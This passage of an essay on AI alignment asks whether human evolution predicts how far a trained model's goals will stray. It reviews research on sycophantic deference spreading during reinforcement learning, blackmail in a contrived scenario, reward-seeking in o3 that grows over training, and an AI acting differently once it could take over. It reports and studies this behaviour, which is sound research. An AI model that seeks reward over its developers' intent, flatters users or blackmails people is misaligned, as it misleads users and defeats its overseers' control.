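Pope seems right that evolution is a poor guide to how far a trained network's goals will stray, because evolution involves two levels of learning and selection never acts on the learned preferences themselves. But it doesn't follow that the network's goals will stray only a little. Sourbut also suggests a different comparison, in which training corresponds to the evolution of the genome, and what a model learns from its context while in use corresponds to learning within a lifetime. AI systems that learned a great deal after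 training would fit this comparison better than ordinary chatbots do.

### Finer updates and better data

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa argues that training is much finer-grained than evolution. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce behavior, can use feedback after a single episode, and combines what is learned from many episodes in one model. Developers can also change the data and the objective when they notice a problem. If AIs began to kill people, for example, developers could add many training situations in which a model should not kill. Animal breeders facing a similar problem would have to wait dozens of generations for suitable mutations to appear and spread.

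A critic replied that faster feedback does not make a crude process more precise. Kwa answered that speed helps mainly when combined with the ability to respond to new problems, and did not claim that these advantages would be enough to make advanced AI safe.

In the example with x and y, an exact gradient reaches the line a + b = 1 sooner than a noisy one, but it does not select the right point on that line, whereas new examples in which y is −1 do. Kwa's points about what developers can do are therefore more relevant to the risk argument than the points about the precision of each update.

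The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a related case for dense supervision. Natural selection acted only on reproductive success, which many different motives could promote, whereas developers can specify the desired output for billions of inputs. This is a real advantage, but coverage matters as well as quantity, because a billion more examples in which x equals y would not reduce the ambiguity between x and y.

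The optimist also argues that neural networks favor simple functions, so they often generalize correctly when several functions fit the training data. Even the pessimist agrees that the shortest program for modular arithmetic on numbers up to a googol would probably work on larger numbers. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning also favors simplicity. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform well, and confirms this in a small grid world.

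A preference for simplicity makes some solutions that fit the data more likely than others, so it is a mistake to treat them all as equally probable. But this preference does not necessarily favor the intended goal, since "output x" and "output y" are equally simple.

### Selective breeding as an alternative

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training because people deliberately shape the training. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks people bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction) would quite likely be both across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly people kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until people were far more capable than they are now.

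Dogs are encouraging in this respect, but breeding has also produced surprises. *The Standard Analogy* mentions that when breeders selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive chickens that made their neighbors less productive. This is frequency dependence again, because each hen's success came partly at the expense of the others. The optimist replies that the breeders had not thought carefully about what they were selecting for, and that careful developers could do better.

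A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, offered another objection in a personal capacity. A tiger's orange coat hides it from prey that cannot tell orange from green, though humans see it easily. Because selection acted only on what the prey could see, the coat's actual color was free to vary, and training may similarly leave an AI free to vary in ways its testers cannot see. The staff member added that dogs, unlike AIs, start out as something well understood.

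AI developers may also have to consider how an AI would behave once it could take over the world, a change in circumstances that dog breeders never face. Developers could try to stage such an opportunity, but a capable AI might not believe it. In terms of the example, this is a case where y is −1 that developers cannot put into the training data. This is the most serious objection to the breeding analogy, because the analogy's main advantage is that it includes developers' control over the data, and that control cannot help with examples they are unable to create.

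### Traits that spread during training

Researchers can also apply the mathematics of selection to AI training directly, without using human evolution as evidence. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for reinforcement learning. Each prompt-answer pair is a type, and its relative fitness is the factor by which a training step changes its probability. An answer that flatters the user still flatters them after the update, so the transmission term is zero for traits of this kind. The change in such a trait's frequency then equals its covariance with relative fitness.

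Suppose a model copies a user's suggested answer 40% of the time and does the arithmetic itself 60% of the time, getting half of those problems right. The reward depends only on correctness, and a training step multiplies the weight of every correct answer by 1.1. If the suggestions are right 75% of the time, copying rises from 40% to 40.6%. If they are right only 25% of the time, copying falls to 39.4%.

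Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a language model with half a billion parameters. They rewarded it for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. They varied how often the suggestions were right, and did three runs of 100 updates at each level. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the final models. But one of the three runs at 50%, two of the three at 75%, and two of the three at 90% produced models that followed nearly every wrong suggestion.

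The Price equation reproduced the average change in this tendency to within 0.016. Because the equation is an identity and the calculation uses the updated model's probabilities, the match mainly shows that the sampling errors were small. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation accounts for changes but does not forecast them.

The difference between runs is more informative. Under the same conditions, training for correct answers produced a model that deferred to the user in some runs but not in others. Always copying a suggestion that is right 75% of the time earns a reward only 75% of the time, whereas a model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. The runs that produced deference therefore reached a worse solution rather than an equally good alternative.

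Other experiments support the claim that the link between training data and behavior is complicated. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits that a Gemini model had acquired by imitating another model's answers. The traits included confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with those of a different model removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

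Unexpected generalization can also be helpful. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a study in which researchers rewarded a model for good behavior in realistic scenarios and found improvements in other areas too. OpenAI's examples include admitting uncertainty about a scientific conclusion and staying open to correction during a long business task. Whether encouraging or worrying, results like these are better evidence about AI than human evolution is, because they come from training AI models.

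### Do models learn to seek reward?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for one unintended goal, reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Using synthetic documents, they taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users or developers, wanted something else. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

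This result does not fit the analogy with evolution well. Most people do not try to maximize their genetic fitness even after they learn what it is, whereas the later versions of o3 moved closer to the standard used to score them. Training for a reward can evidently make a model aim more at what earns the reward. This is still worrying, because a grader only approximates what developers want, and a model that aims to score well may behave badly where that approximation fails.

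The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the failed replication does not identify what produced the effect in o3.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a general framework for such questions, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. Sharing vocabulary with population genetics does not make it a version of the Price equation. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a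 similar conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at the start.

Multiplicative weights can illustrate why. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit specific to that environment or through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each round of training takes place in one environment and multiplies the weights of that environment's habit and the general strategy by 1.01. The general strategy starts out a thousand times less common than each habit. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, the ratio between the general strategy and that environment's habit is unchanged. If the 1,000 rounds are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, each habit grows for 10 rounds while the general strategy grows for all 1,000, which makes it about 19 times as common as each habit.

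The calculation assumes that the general strategy succeeds as often as the habits do, and that practice in one environment strengthens it fully in the others. If working out what the grader rewards took effort and lowered the strategy's success rate, or if the skill carried over only partly, the strategy would need a greater variety of environments or a better start to outcompete the habits.
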